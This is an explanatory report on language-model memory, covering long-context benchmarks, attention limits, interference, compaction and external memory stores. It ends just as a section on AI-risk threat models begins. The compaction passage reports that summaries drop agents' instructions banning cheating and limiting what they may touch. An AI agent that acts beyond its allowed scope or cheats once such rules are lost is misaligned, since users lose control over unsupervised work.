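Models have become much better at answering from their weights alone, and some have also become much better at abstaining. GPT-5 got no points for avoiding hallucination in *A Definition of AGI*, and when it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one four times out of five. Google's Gemini 4 Argon now does so only 4 percent of the time, the lowest rate in the test. But it is not the most knowledgeable model. Its net score was outside the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

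Claude Fable 5.1 has the best accuracy, but it still gives a wrong answer to about two thirds of the questions it doesn't get right. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. On a test that counts only correct answers, Claude Fable 5.1 scores about 9 points in 100 higher than Gemini 4 Carbon. If each error lost nine points, as in Kalai and colleagues' strictest example, Carbon would score about 18 per 100 questions and Fable about −130. Neither model was tested under that rule, and Fable might have abstained more often if it had been.

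## How reliably models use the text in front of them

A model that can't recall a fact from its weights can still answer correctly if its context window contains text that states the fact. The window holds a pasted document word for word, which now gives the model a nearly perfect memory of it for some kinds of questions. But the best models of 2026 still miss or misread text in the window when answering other kinds, because of how they process it.

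### How attention works

Almost all large language models read with a mechanism called attention. In each of the model's layers, every token in the window leaves behind two lists of numbers. One is its key, which works like the label on a folder. The other is its value, which is the information in the folder. To produce the next token, each layer takes four steps:

1. It computes another list of numbers, the query, which represents what would be useful at this point in the text.
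2. It compares the query with every stored key and scores how well each one matches.
3. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent.
4. It multiplies each stored value by its share, adds up the results and passes the total on.

Each layer makes several such comparisons in parallel, each with its own keys and queries. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token.

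A model blends everything in the window in proportion to each token's share of attention, whereas a computer that opens a file reads only that file. A sentence can be in the window and still have almost no effect on the answer, because its keys matched the query poorly or because many other tokens matched about as well.

The third step uses a formula called softmax, which gives a token with score s a share proportional to e^s, where e is about 2.718. One extra point of score therefore makes a share about 2.7 times larger. Suppose the traveler bound for Singapore keeps changing her flight and then asks a chatbot for the date. Every date she has mentioned was once her flight date, so all of them match the query. If the current date scores 2 and each old date scores 1, the attention divides like this:

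| Old dates in the window | Share of the current date | Combined share of the old dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | 48% | 52% |
| 10 | 21% | 79% |

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified model with a single layer that copies whatever it attends to, so the share of attention each date gets is also the chance that the model answers with that date. With ten old dates in the text, the current date is still the most likely single answer, but the model gives an old one almost four times in five.

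Irrelevant text competes for attention too. If n other tokens all have the same score, a token must score ln n points higher than them to get half of the attention. That lead is 2.3 points for 10 other tokens, 11.8 for 128,000 and 13.8 for a million. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) call this softmax crowding in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. It is one of their three reasons for thinking that models can use far less of a window than its official size. The other two are that models get little training on distant positions, and that the numbers that encode a token's position work less well over long distances.

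Their paper discusses windows of 128,000 tokens, and its pessimistic conclusions apply less well to simple lookup today. By the formula above, a window eight times as long requires a lead only about two points larger. A distinctive sentence can get that lead even in a very long text, but a sentence with many near copies is much less likely to, because the copies match the query almost as well.

### How much text fits

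OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's most capable model. At most 922,000 of those tokens can be input, which leaves 128,000 for output. The input limit is about 690,000 English words, or eight to nine times the length of the first *Harry Potter* book. Google's Gemini models have offered windows of a million tokens since 2024, and in some cases two million, according to R&D World.

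Filling such a window is expensive. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and doubles the rate for requests with more than 272,000 tokens, so one question about 922,000 tokens of new text costs about $18, not counting the model's answer. A second question about the same text costs about $2 if the service can reuse its earlier processing.

The official size only determines how much text fits. Researchers also measure effective context length, which *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) describes as the longest input at which a model's accuracy stays above a fixed threshold. This length depends on the task. A model can have an effective length of a million tokens for finding a sentence but a far shorter one for working out the combined effect of a long series of changes.

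### Finding one distinct passage

In the simplest test, known as a needle in a haystack, the tester hides an unusual sentence in a long text and asks the model about it. Attention is well suited to this task because the hidden sentence's keys match the question and almost nothing else in the text does.

Models used to be unreliable even at using text in front of them. A 2024 study, *Lost in the Middle*, found that they used information near the beginning or end of a long input better than information in the middle. The strongest models have now mostly overcome this problem for simple lookup. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on inputs of 512,000 tokens and found that they had nearly reached the maximum score on recall tasks. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) found that Jev, a model that chooses its answer in a single pass,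 was right in all 105 lookup conditions, wherever the target was, although the longest text had only 20,000 tokens. In work on so-called knowledge objects, a model also made no errors when looking up facts from a list of up to 7,000.

The published scores are a little lower at a million tokens. For finding a single item, CodingFleet, a company blog, reports scores of 99 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 89 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These figures call for some caution, because the blog elsewhere gives two different Gemini models the same score.

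A current model can take in several novels' worth of text and find one odd sentence on request, which no human reader could do reliably. For this kind of question, the popular idea that AI has perfect memory is close to correct.

### Telling similar passages apart

A harder test, multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), fills a long conversation with similar items and requires the model to reproduce one of them. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example of a request for the second poem about tapirs. The conversation contains several poems on that topic, so the model must also keep track of their order. The most widely quoted version has eight similar items, called needles.

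Scores on this version were low until recently. R&D World reports that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 77 percent at 128,000 tokens but 26.3 percent at a million. This drop is context rot, which The Decoder calls a known problem with larger windows. By March 2026, models differed greatly. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) lists 76 percent at a million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36.6 percent for GPT-5.4, although both companies advertised million-token windows.

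The newest figures are much higher. OpenAI's September 2026 release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scores 96.3 percent on inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens.

| Model | Score on shorter input | Score near one million tokens | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 18.5% | R&D World |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% (128,000 tokens) | 26.3% | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
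| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% | OpenAI |

These comparisons are rough. Some scores are for inputs of a million tokens and others are for a range that starts at about half that. OpenAI also measured its own models and published their best results from any effort setting, and its table has no MRCR scores for rival models. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, took the results as a sign that OpenAI may have solved a long-standing problem, but he was commenting on the company's figures and had not repeated the test.

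Newer models don't always use long text better, even when they improve in other respects. Claude Opus 4.7 was better at programming than Opus 4.6, but allthings.how reports that its score on this test fell from 78.3 to 32.2 percent at a million tokens and from 91.9 to 59.2 percent at 256,000 tokens.

A model can also score well because the test stops before its performance declines. *Long Context Benchmarks* notes that GPT-5.2 looked almost perfect in OpenAI's published results, but those results stopped at 256,000 tokens. The decline at greater lengths became visible only with GPT-5.4's larger window.

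### Information that keeps changing

Psychologists call it proactive interference when older memories get in the way of newer ones. For example, someone with a new phone number may keep giving people the old one. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) adapted a standard test of proactive interference for language models.

In their test, a model reads a stream of entries that keeps assigning new words to the same categories. A very small version might look like this:

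fruit: plum; metal: zinc; fruit: fig; metal: tin; fruit: pear; metal: iron

The model must then give the latest word for each category, so the right answers are "pear" and "iron". If the model answers "fig" for fruit, an old entry has interfered with the current one. If it answers "mango", which never appeared, it has hallucinated.

Wang and Sun used up to 46 categories and gave each one between 3 and 400 words. They mixed the categories at random, except that the same one never came up twice in a row. The largest stream had 18,400 entries, of which 46 were current and 18,354 were out of date. The instructions named the categories before and after the stream, and the right entry was always the last one in its category, so the model did not have to search for an obscure detail.

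Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. There are about seven doublings between 3 and 400, so a model that fell from 100 percent to zero over that range would lose about 14 points per doubling. It would lose as much between 3 and 6 updates as between 200 and 400. Medium-sized models started with perfect scores and, with one exception, ended at zero. The largest models declined more slowly.

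With few updates, the models' wrong answers were mostly words that had come just before the current one. As updates accumulated, the models gave words from much earlier in the stream, and eventually many words that had not appeared at all.

### Why length is not the whole explanation

More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the length the same. The stream always had 46 categories with 125 or 350 updates each, but the question covered anywhere from one category to all 46. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when asked about two categories and scored below 5 percent when asked about all 46.

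This shows that length alone can't explain the failures, but the models also had to give more answers in the harder condition. Guo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using pairs of prompts with the same 320 lines, except that in one version the earlier entries were for differently named variables, so they didn't compete with the right one. GPT-4o and three open models with 70 to 72 billion weights answered every question about that version correctly. All four made mistakes when the variable they were asked about had 64 old values.

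*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), a follow-up to Wang and Sun's work, tested whether models could recall either the first or the last word in each category. The models recalled the first words more easily, even though those were farthest from the question, so distance can't be the main problem.

Among 30 open models, Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted interference better, but the size of the context window made no significant difference. Longer entries made the task harder. With 20 updates per category, replacing each word with a string of ten words brought every model below 40 percent accuracy.

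Wang and Sun then told the models to forget all earlier updates to a category. This raised accuracy by less than 10 points, and many of the remaining errors were words from just before the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange in the middle of the stream worked better. In it, a user asked for the current words, an assistant answered, and the user announced a new list. With this exchange added, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 updates as it had with 30 to 45. But the exchange works by making the model neglect everything before it, so it would be a poor choice for a user who needs some of the earlier material.

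People seem to handle this kind of interference differently. Wang and Sun cite psychological experiments in which people's accuracy fell at first and then leveled off, probably because they discard an old association when they learn a new one. A model's context window keeps every old entry unchanged, so in this case exact storage contributes to the interference.

### How newer models do on the same problem

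Wang and Sun thought this weakness was inherent in the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Their tests ended in May 2025, and later results suggest they were too pessimistic about simple updates. Guo and colleagues wrote 36 conversations in which an identifier, such as the name of a meeting room or storage bin, changed 256 times. GPT-4o, allowed a sentence of reasoning, gave the current identifier in 4 conversations and an old one in 32. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reason at length before they answer, were right in all 36.

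This test asked for one identifier at a time, which is easier than reporting on 46 categories at once but closer to what most users need. In another test, Guo and colleagues had four reasoning models book venues or schedule sessions under requirements that kept changing. The models chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. In the rest, they ran out of space, failed to respond or gave an answer in an unusable form. No model clearly chose a worse option.

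Guo and colleagues also studied why models give outdated answers, using smaller open models whose internal states they could examine. In one conversation, a user says she learns best visually and later says she prefers reading. Near the end, she mentions that visual learning was an earlier choice and no longer applies. When asked for her current preference, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model answers "visual".

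When Qwen gave an old answer, its internal state still contained the current one. A probe trained on that state assigned the current answer an average probability of 85 percent in these cases, and the figure for a Llama model was 82 percent. With randomly shuffled labels, the probes assigned it only 3 to 6 percent. Qwen's attention to old answers was also about 19 percentage points higher when it failed than when it succeeded, after allowing for length. Shifting attention toward the current answer corrected most of these errors without changing any weights.

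Ruscio and Thompson found something similar for facts stored in the weights. A model could hold the right answer and still give a wrong one. Reminders of outdated information can make such errors more likely. When Guo and colleagues moved a statement about an old preference closer to the question, Qwen gave the old answer 37 percent of the time, up from 15 percent, even though the statement made clear that the preference no longer applied. GPT-4o never gave the old answer with the statement in either position.

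### Following a long chain of changes

Replacing one preference with another is simple because the latest statement contains the whole answer. With many other records, the reader has to combine several entries. Suppose a parcel starts on shelf 1, a worker swaps the contents of shelves 1 and 2, and another worker then swaps the contents of shelves 2 and 3. The parcel is now on shelf 3, but that location isn't written anywhere in the log. A reader who misses the first swap will think the parcel is still on shelf 1.

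Guo and colleagues turned this into a test with 16 slots and 2,048 operations, each of which could move the contents of up to four slots. Models had to ignore operations that were canceled or took place only in a trial system, then say which item was in a particular slot. They could not run programs or save notes, but they could reason at length.

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of the 40 questions correctly, compared with the two or three expected from guessing among the 16 items. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and 13 incorrectly, and failed to finish the other 9. Length was not the main obstacle, because the entire log was only about 52,000 tokens for Sol, around 5 percent of a million-token window. When the researchers gave the models the final contents of every slot instead of the log, both answered all 40 questions correctly.

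Opus made one of its mistakes after correctly tracing an item backward through 210 moves. It misread one operation and followed the wrong item from there on. A model that handles each step correctly 99 percent of the time will get through 200 steps without a mistake only about 13 percent of the time. To succeed in about four cases out of five, it would need to be right 99.9 percent of the time at each step.

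Yen and colleagues found the same weakness in longer texts. In one task, based on the game of hiding balls under cups and moving the cups around, the model reads about swaps at 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and has to say where the balls are at one table. Another task involves piles of coins that grow, shrink and change places, and a third involves a market in which traders place and cancel orders. At 512,000 tokens, commercial models that were nearly perfect at recall often did no better on these three tasks than a simple strategy such as guessing at random or assuming that nothing had changed.

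Yen and colleagues point out that a person with enough time could solve all of these puzzles. For the cups, pen and paper would usually be enough, because the person could cross out each old position as soon as it changed. A language model does not automatically keep a running record like this. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* cites research in which models gathered the relevant facts when they reached the question, instead of updating a record along the way. In an experiment that fits this explanation, Yen and colleagues listed the market orders from latest to earliest, and most of the models they tried did almost equally well in either order.

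Jev had a similar problem with much shorter texts. According to *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Jev could find every individual update to a user's list of projects. But when the answer depended on 16 updates together, its accuracy fell to between 53 and 80 percent. Of its 145 wrong answers, 134 were earlier versions of the same user's list.

A model can make up for the missing record by writing out each step as it reasons, but this takes a lot of text. Many of the models that Yen and colleagues tested worked through the swaps one by one until they reached their output limit. Doubling the limit for open models from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens brought little or no improvement.

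In ordinary use, a model could often avoid losing track of a parcel by writing a short program to process the log. Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code because many real records are too loosely structured for it. For example, a year of emails about a building project has no fixed format, and a later message may change an earlier decision without mentioning it. The tests are therefore better evidence about records like these than about a tidy warehouse log. They did not include GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

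### Combining scattered evidence

Some questions require a model to combine many separate pieces of information, whose order doesn't matter. GraphWalks tests this with a long list of one-way connections between points. One type of question asks for a point's "parents", which are the points that lead directly to it. If A leads to C, B leads to C and C leads to D, the parents of C are A and B. To identify them, the model must find every connection that leads to C. Another type asks which points lie a certain number of steps from a starting point, so the model must find one set of connections before it knows which to look for next.

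CodingFleet reports that, at a million tokens, GPT-5.5 scored 58.5 percent on the parents type of GraphWalks problem and 45.4 percent on the second type. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72 percent and about 40 percent. Both models scored about 75 percent on MRCR at that length, far above their scores on the second type. CodingFleet is a weak source, however, and these models are no longer the newest. Under the heading of long context, OpenAI gives only MRCR scores for Astra, and Astra's near-perfect result there doesn't show how well it would do on GraphWalks.

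Other questions require a model to find a pattern in many examples. Yen and colleagues gave models a chess player's past games and asked for that player's next move in a position that did not appear in that player's collected games. They also asked models to predict market movements and world events from earlier cases. More examples should make a pattern easier to find, and some models did improve as the input grew to a moderate length. With longer inputs, performance usually declined, and many commercial models barely beat simple guessing strategies at 512,000 tokens.

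These failures are partly due to the difficulty of the subject, since nobody can predict markets reliably from any amount of text. But some clearly came from poor use of the examples. In a market task with 128,000 tokens of input, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B found that the answer in two examples was the same as the last number in the data. It applied this as the rule without using the remaining examples and got the answer wrong.

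## Whether notes, search and summaries make up for the limits

A model that misreads a million-token input may still handle a few hundred tokens well, if they are the right ones. External memory relies on this. Whether or not people count it as the system's own memory, it helps only if the right item reaches the model intact.

### Four steps from a remark to an answer

Before a chatbot can tell the traveler in a later session that she flies on 14 July, four things have to happen:

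1. Someone or something writes the date down.
2. The date stays in storage unaltered.
3. A search finds it when she asks.
4. The model uses it in the answer.

Suppose each of the four steps works 95 percent of the time and fails independently of the others. All four then succeed 81 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so almost one answer in five goes wrong. Making one step perfect raises the success rate only to 86 percent. If a question depends on three separate notes, and each has to pass through all four steps, the system gets everything it needs only 54 percent of the time.

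In practice, failures are often related. A vague note, for example, is harder both to find and to use. But the calculation shows that a system made of good parts can still forget a lot.

### Search by similarity and search by key

Most retrieval systems search by similarity. A separate model turns each stored passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software does the same with the question and returns the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's.

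Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The question about the flight is (3, 4), a note about the flight is (4, 3) and a note about the user's cat is (4, −3). The usual measure of similarity multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds the results and divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Each vector here has length 5, so the flight note scores (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96, and the cat note scores (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.

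A search of this kind can find a note about a flight when the user asks about "travel plans". However, it mainly measures what a passage is about, and two passages on the same subject can give different facts. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested this with 40 short documents in ten groups. Within a group, the documents were almost identical but gave different values, such as the strength of the same drug in different trials. Similarity search put the right document first 20 percent of the time, which is no better than picking one from the group at random. The same problem arises when a traveler has rebooked twice and her three notes differ only in the date.

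Similarity search also returns the closest passage even when no stored passage answers the question. A designer can set a minimum similarity score, but then the search will miss some useful passages.

The alternative is to store each fact under an exact key, like the label on a drawer. Near duplicates cause no confusion as long as their keys differ, and looking up a key with no record returns a clear "not found". But in Zahn and Chana's system, a small model converts each question into a key, and it produced the wrong key for 20 percent of questions with unusual phrasing, so the system missed facts that were in the store. The key must also include every detail that separates one record from another. If it names the drug and the protein but not the trial, the results of three trials end up under the same key.

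Similarity search and keys can work together. Zahn and Chana ran a similarity search first, then measured how alike the top results were. If they were too alike, the software used keys to choose among them. This raised accuracy on the near duplicates from 20 to 100 percent and did not worsen results on an ordinary search test, although they tried it with only one embedding model.

### Why repeated summaries lose detail

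Search can only find text that still exists, and compaction can remove text for good. Scaffolds usually replace old text with a summary when a session has filled 90 to 95 percent of the context window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Some scaffolds instead delete old tool results or trim the message history. *Compaction*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists both options alongside summaries.

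*KVMem* (2026) explains why no summary can be completely safe. Because a summary leaves things out, two different histories can produce the same summary. A user flying on 14 July and another flying on 15 July might both be summarised as "is flying to Singapore in July". Even a far better model can't work out the date from that summary. Whoever writes the summary has to guess which details later questions will need.

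Repeated summarizing makes the problem worse. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the model writes each new summary from the previous one and whatever has happened since. The model does not go back to the original text, so a detail lasts only if every summary keeps it. If each summary has a 90 percent chance of keeping a detail, the detail has a 35 percent chance of remaining after ten rounds and a 12 percent chance after twenty.

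A summary can also make a guess look like a fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 compaction prompts from widely used systems and found that most call for decisions and next steps. The model therefore writes its own plans into the summary. Once the original text is gone, it can't distinguish those plans from what it found out. A coding assistant that suspected the login code was causing a fault might then proceed as if it had confirmed this.

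### The Knowledge Objects study

A March 2026 preprint by Zahn and Chana compares three places to keep the same facts: the context window, a summary and an outside store. Zahn and Chana invented thousands of drug measurements, such as a binding strength of 47.3 for compound DRG-0042 and target TGT-017. They put these in Claude Sonnet 4.5's 200,000-token context window and asked for particular values.

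Claude answered almost perfectly with up to 7,000 facts, which filled 97.5 percent of its context window. It made no errors except in one of five repetitions, when it scored 97 percent at two of the numbers of facts tested. It also made no errors with 1,000 facts designed to be easy to confuse.

They then described three ways in which this memory fails in longer use:

- **Capacity:** Each fact took about 27 tokens. With 8,000 facts, the text no longer fit and the service rejected the request. A window of a million tokens would hold about 36,000 such facts.
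- **Compaction loss:** Claude summarized 2,000 facts, cutting 111,000 characters to about 3,000. The researchers then asked about 20 of the facts. Claude got 40 percent right and said it lacked the information for the other 60 percent. It invented nothing.
- **Goal drift:** The researchers scattered 20 project decisions through a conversation of 88 turns and then summarized it repeatedly, with more work between the rounds. One decision was to retry a failed request seven times instead of the usual three.

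The table shows what happened to the 20 decisions, averaged over five repetitions.

| Rounds of compaction | Total compression | Kept | Partly kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 17 times | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 31 times | 46% | 1% | 53% |

Goal drift is the most serious of the three because nothing draws attention to it. If a user asks for a lost measurement, the model can check its summary and find that the measurement is missing. But nobody asks about the retry limit while the model is writing code, so it uses the usual three retries and continues without expressing any doubt.

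The figure of 60 percent for lost facts is shaky. The original facts averaged about 55 characters each, so a 3,000-character summary has room for only about 55 of them in full, or less than 3 percent. Even with drastically shortened entries, it couldn't hold 800 compounds, targets and values. The test had only 20 questions, so chance may have played a large part. The result is also hard to reconcile with another test in the same paper, which used a milder, tenfold compression. There, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 answered nothing correctly, and Claude Opus kept 15 percent. The typical loss for lists of unrelated numbers is therefore probably well above 60 percent. Ordinary conversation is more repetitive, so summaries should preserve more of it.

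Zahn and Chana's remedy is to store each fact as a "knowledge object", a record with a subject, a relation, a value and a source. The software calculates each record's address from its subject and relation, so it can go straight to the right record however many there are. The system answered every question correctly with 10,000 facts. Each question cost about 0.2 cents, compared with 57 cents when Claude read 7,000 facts in its window. On 19 questions that required two facts from a set of 500, the system got 15 right, while Claude got 6 right with all 500 facts in its window.

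Zahn and Chana were testing their own proposal, and some of the comparisons favor it. The outside store lost nothing because it was never summarized, and a plain text file would have kept the facts just as well. Ordinary similarity search also scored 100 percent on the drug measurements at every size, and did worse only on the near duplicates. All the facts were artificial, and each had one correct value. In real use, a model would first have to turn a rambling conversation into tidy records, and they leave most of that problem to future work.

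### What disappears during long tasks

Salle and colleagues studied compaction in more realistic work. Their agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, reproduced research papers, rebuilt existing programs from scratch and trained small language models. The researchers varied how early compaction began. At the earliest setting, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 rounds of compaction per run.

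The timing of compaction made no clear difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with million-token windows that went through compaction regularly. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored about 0.60 on the research papers with later compaction and 0.38 with the earliest.

The newer models probably did well because most of their progress was on disk. If a summary left something out, the agent could reread its own files, but it could not recover its instructions this way. The prompt for rebuilding a program banned three kinds of cheating: copying the original, using the internet and submitting work derived from the original. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, and the tenth left out about two.

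Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in records of real users' sessions. Compaction dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The figures for the three rules are rough, since they come from only two programs and another model judged what was missing. An agent may also follow a rule that is no longer in its context because it would not have cheated anyway. But the results agree with Zahn and Chana's, and they concern the instructions a user would least want an unsupervised agent to lose.

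A scaffold can prevent part of this loss by keeping the original prompt word for word in the context window throughout the session. A restriction that the user adds three hours later can still be lost, unless the scaffold identifies it and keeps it too.

Keeping everything in the window can make an agent perform worse. *Less Context, Better Agents* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Microsoft study in which agents were given 50 tasks in business software. With their full history in the window, they completed 71.0 percent. When the scaffold pruned old material and added a summary, they completed 91.6 percent and used 37 percent as many tokens. A summary that removes clutter can therefore help a model more than the lost details hurt it, at least if the task doesn't depend on those details.

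### Astra's notes in Codex

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a way for GPT-6 Astra to avoid relying on repeated summaries in Codex, the company's programming assistant. According to OpenAI, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows. If the notes leave out a requirement or a test result, Astra can still find it in the old messages and tool outputs. A user wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, that Codex can also open a fresh window and continue from the saved notes and history. The feature was off by default at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

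*Building an internal agent*, a programmer's account of a company's in-house system, describes a scaffold that starts compaction when the context window is 80 percent full and saves the previous window as a file the agent can search.

This repairs the defect that *KVMem* describes. The text behind the notes still exists, so a detail that seemed unimportant at first is no longer lost for good. But Astra still has to look for it. The gap is easy to notice if its notes record that a fix failed but not why, whereas if they omit an instruction never to touch a certain folder, Astra has no cue in them to search for it.

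OpenAI has published no measurement of what the feature contributes, and no independent one seems to exist yet. Tests of similar designs point in different directions:

- In one of their setups, Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. On the research papers, this gave the models with million-token windows no advantage over a plain summary, and the score of GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.
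- Vaughan (2026), in *PRO-LONG and the Lossless Memory Thesis*, reports a study in which programming agents with a searchable log of the whole session scored 18 percentage points higher than the same agents without it.
- He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, added a search of the original conversations to three systems that kept only processed notes. Their scores on a test of chat memory rose by 3 to 9 points.

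One possible explanation is that an archive helps most when it holds details that exist nowhere else. Salle and colleagues' agents already had most of what they needed in their working files, whereas a chatbot has only the conversation. None of the three tests used Astra, which may search its own history better than older models.

### Tests of memory over many sessions

LongMemEval is a widely used test of whether a chatbot remembers past conversations. *RecMem* (2026) describes the standard version, which has 500 questions, each with a history of about 115,000 tokens, or 30 to 40 chat sessions. Some questions test recall of a detail that the user or assistant mentioned once, and others require the system to apply a preference or combine remarks from several sessions. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) notes that the test also covers dates, facts that have changed, and questions the system should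 decline to answer.

Companies and researchers who build memory systems report high scores. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) gives 95.6 percent for its own system and 94.9 percent for a rival, Mastra. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) gives 94.4 percent for Mem0's product.

He and colleagues tested eleven other memory systems under similar conditions and compared them with a plain similarity search of the original conversations. The table shows the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

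| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No history | 17.6% |
| Notes from one of eleven memory systems | 63–84% |
| The whole history | 84% |
| Passages from two rounds of similarity search | 90% |
| Only the passages that contain the answer | 92.8% |

None of the eleven systems beat the plain search, even though they did much more work. The researchers used only a fifth of the questions with this model, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance. But the same search also came first with two other models.

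The elaborate systems lost information at different steps. PlugMem kept only about 80 percent of a sample of facts fully intact when it wrote its notes. MemoryOS kept 98 percent intact but still scored 10 points lower than plain search with Luna, so most of its problems must have come at a later step. He and colleagues found that processing can split a fact across several notes, bury it among unrelated ones or reword it so it no longer resembles the question. The fact is still stored, but a search is less likely to find it.

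Notes did better than plain search on some harder questions. On MINT-Eval, which tests memory when many pieces of information interfere with one another, plain search scored 34.5 percent with Luna, and two of the eleven memory systems scored about 38 percent. PersonaMem-v2 tests whether a model can infer what a user is like from indirect remarks. Luna scored only about 70 percent on it even when given exactly the right passages, so better storage or search could not have fixed the remaining errors.

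LongMemEval is also less demanding than its name suggests, because 115,000 tokens fit easily into a current context window. A newer test, BEAM, uses conversations of up to 10 million tokens. Mem0 reports that its product scored 64.1 percent on the million-token version, about 30 points lower than on LongMemEval.

### Learning how a workplace operates

In *LongMemEval-V2*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory can make an agent something like an experienced colleague. They collected records of agents working on websites such as an online shop and a company's internal service desk. They wrote 451 questions that someone who had worked with these sites for a while could answer, such as how a page is laid out, what steps a task requires and which problems keep coming up. Some questions contain a false assumption that the system has to notice.

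The smaller version of the test provides 100 records, or about 25 million tokens, and the larger one provides about 500 records, or 115 million. Both are many times larger than a million-token context window. Many of the answers appear only in records of failed attempts, so a system that saved only its successes would miss them. Without the records, the best of the leading models tested answered only 14.1 percent of the questions correctly, excluding questions with false assumptions.

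| Method | Accuracy, 25 million tokens | Accuracy, 115 million tokens | Time per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search of the records | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 seconds |
| Similarity search of records and notes | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2–0.3 seconds |
| AgentRunbook-R, which searches three kinds of notes and records | 58.6% | 57.0% | About 26 seconds |
| Codex, searching the records as files | 69.9% | 68.7% | About 3 minutes |
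| AgentRunbook-C, an agent with instructions and tools for searching the files | 74.9% | 70.1% | About 2 minutes |

Wu and colleagues designed both AgentRunbook systems, but Codex, an ordinary product, did nearly as well as the better of the two. It can open a record, follow a lead and search again. Its accuracy dropped by only about one point when it had nearly five times as much material to search. But it is slow, and few users would wait three minutes each time a chatbot had to remember something.

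Codex made mistakes even when it didn't have to search for the records. When the researchers gave it just the files that contained the answers, it got about 90 percent of all questions right but only 52 percent of those about recurring problems. These experiments used fairly small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and a model with 9 billion weights, so the strongest models of late 2026 might score considerably higher.

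Answering questions about the past is also easier than acting on it. *When Does Memory Help?* introduces a test called MERIT, which checks what the agent does. If a delivery address has changed, for example, an agent could state the new address correctly when asked but still fail such a test by sending the parcel to the old one.

### Deleting a record

People sometimes want a system to forget something, and information is much easier to delete from external memory than from a model's weights. If a user deletes the note about her flight, the scaffold will no longer find it. But the flight date may survive in the original chat, a later summary or a backup, and other records, such as a hotel booking in Singapore that starts on 15 July, may show roughly when she flies.

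Deleting a record also doesn't change the model's weights. Suppose a company removes its founder's biography from the database behind its chatbot. If her birthplace appears in hundreds of public articles, the model probably learned it in training and can still state it. The company can instruct the model not to answer, but the fact remains in the weights. For a private detail that was never in the training text, such as the traveler's flight date, deleting every copy is enough.

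### Which of the five tests external memory can meet

A store that keeps the original text can pass the tests of capacity and fidelity and, for facts, the test of persistence too. A store that keeps only notes or summaries is weaker on fidelity, because it depends on what the model included and how accurately the model recorded it.

Good search software can find one record among millions, but the model often has to decide to search, choose the right search terms and recognize the answer when it appears. Results on LongMemEval-V2 suggest that retrieval still fails fairly often in large archives, even when the archive is complete.

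Looking up records by an exact key makes gaps easier to notice, because the lookup clearly fails when a record is missing. With similarity search, the model has to judge whether the closest passage answers the question, and abstain if it doesn't.

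## Which arguments about AI risk need perfect memory

Whether these memory failures make AI less dangerous depends on what a dangerous system would have to remember. A threat model is an account of how an AI system could cause harm and which abilities it would need. A skeptic could object that well-known threat models implicitly assume perfect memory, so evidence of forgetting counts against them. Five published arguments show to what extent this objection is right.

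### Copies that pool what they learn

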